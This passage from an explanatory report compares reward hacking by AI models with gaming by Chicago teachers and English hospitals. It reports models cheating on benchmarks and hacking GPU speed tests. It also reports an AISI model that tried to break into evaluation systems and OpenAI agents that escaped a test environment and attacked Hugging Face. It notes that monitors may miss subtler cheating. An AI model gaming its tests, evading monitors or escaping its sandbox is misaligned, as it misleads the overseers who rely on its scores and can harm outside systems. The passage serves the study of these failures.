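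Evaluators also disagree about what to count. Hoang's result suggests that some of what looked like cheating on the chess task was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, while an earlier audit of the same benchmark by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The two figures have different denominators, but the difference would still be large if both were shares of all runs, because cheated passes made up about 15% of Kouremetis's runs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared detection methods on programming problems. A language model that judged the code caught unambiguous cases well, and held-out tests added little. *SpecBench* relies on held-out tests alone, so its gap measures something different from a cheating rate.

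### How often and how badly

Harm can rise even as the rate of exploitation falls. A model that cheats in 10% of runs and does $100 of damage each time causes an average of $10 of damage per run, while one that cheats in 1% of runs and does $5,000 of damage each time causes an average of $50.

AISI says of its own results that a more capable model may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if it cheats no more often. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but AISI thinks it might have got into less secure systems. Faisal describes a worse incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped an offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer. In a table of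 cheating rates, either episode would count the same as copying an answer from a nearby file.

In the GPU study, GPT-5.1-Codex had a smaller share of hacked results than Claude Opus 4.5 (70.5% against 84.0%), but its isolated speed gains overstated the real ones by more on average (0.96 against 0.70, relative to the starting speed). The uncertainty on the 0.96 figure is about a quarter of its value, and overstatement is not the same as harm, so this is at most suggestive evidence that a model can hack less often but with larger effects.

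The best available data on the severity of harm outside tests are rough. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and only 6% concern reward hacking as such. They can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per use, because no one knows how many sessions passed without incident.

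### Teachers and high-stakes tests

In some institutions, the stakes attached to a measure rose from one year to the next while the people subject to it stayed about as able as before. In 1996 Chicago's public school system began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low on a standardized test. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading.

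Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used test results from 1993 to 2000 to look for teachers or administrators who altered answer sheets. They searched for classrooms that had both a jump in scores that vanished the following year and an improbable pattern of answers, such as many pupils sharing an identical run of responses. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms a year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. After 1996, cheating rose in low-scoring classrooms, which had the most to lose.

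The school district then let the two economists test their method. In 2002 it gave about 120 classes a second, supervised exam. Classes the method flagged scored more than a full grade level lower on average, while classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept their gains. Few studies of AI models include such a direct check of their cheating detector.

Someone who changes a pupil's answers is intervening on the metric to serve his own aims, so this is both causal and adversarial failure. In a separate study of the same policy, Jacob (2005) found that scores rose sharply on the high-stakes test, but that younger pupils did no better on a state exam with no stakes. For them, the proxy rose while the nearest thing to an independent measure of the goal stayed level. Jacob also found that teachers moved time away from science and social studies, as the effort-splitting model predicts,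 and pupils may well have learned less in those subjects.

### Targets in English health care

From 2001 the English health service published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and managers of badly rated ones could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared the reported results with inspections, surveys and parliamentary evidence. By the official figures, the share of emergency department patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in 2004.

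Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but in an independent survey only 77% said they had. Errors of memory are probably too small to explain the whole gap. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to fall under the limit. Services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they classified that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

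In other cases the target hurt patients directly. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which had no target. A consultant there estimated that at least 25 patients lost some vision over two years as a result. Without falsifying anything, the hospital shifted a limited resource from an unmeasured service to a measured one, as the robot does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and care for those patients got worse.

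A gamed target can still do good on balance. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) used the bunching of departures just before the four-hour limit to estimate what waiting times would have been without it. They found that the policy shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, and also led doctors to admit more patients. These findings are compatible with Bevan and Hood's evidence of manipulation, because managers who faked some records also sped up real care.

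### How far incentives resemble optimization power

In the effort-splitting model, the stakes are the payment per point, w, and the ability to game is the return on faking, s. Chicago's policy raised w, which gave teachers more reason to alter answer sheets without making them any better at it. The school data therefore support the claim that stronger incentives increase gaming where gaming is available, but provide almost no evidence about what happens when the agent becomes more capable.

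Like a higher w, reinforcement learning presses harder on the same score, but it also teaches skills, so it raises s and may give the model actions it didn't have before. Most teachers under the same testing policy did not cheat, whether from conscience or fear of being caught, and the worst effects stayed within a minority of classrooms. Copies of one model, by contrast, are likely to share whatever tendency it has. The teachers' motives are easier to establish, because a person who erases a wrong answer and fills in the right one clearly knows what the test is for, while the equivalent claim about a language model is contested.

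### Unplanned failures and unidentified causes

Real use reveals flaws that nobody thought to build, whereas an experimenter usually has to build the flaw, or at least the measure that will reveal it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own held-out tests, it passed 83.3%. Almost all the failures were programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Competent people had chosen the standard suite in good faith as a demanding proxy, but it contained only valid programs and so didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

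Cases like this are harder to assign to a mechanism. The compiler might accept bad programs because the tests omitted them, because the model lacked the skill to make it reject them, or because work on the tested features displaced work on the rest. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that placing a case in one of the four Goodhart categories requires evidence of that category's mechanism, and that a symptom isn't enough. One could look for such evidence here by adding invalid programs to the visible tests and letting the same model continue. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar with tests that combine features, and the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on their compiler task. Missing tests were therefore a large part of the problem on the database task but not on the compiler task, which could not have been learned from the original gaps.

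Rates of detected cheating are also ambiguous. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases, and Jacob and Levitt's method catches only clumsy alterations. If a new model's detected rate is half its predecessor's, the new model may cheat half as often, or it may cheat just as often in ways the monitor misses.
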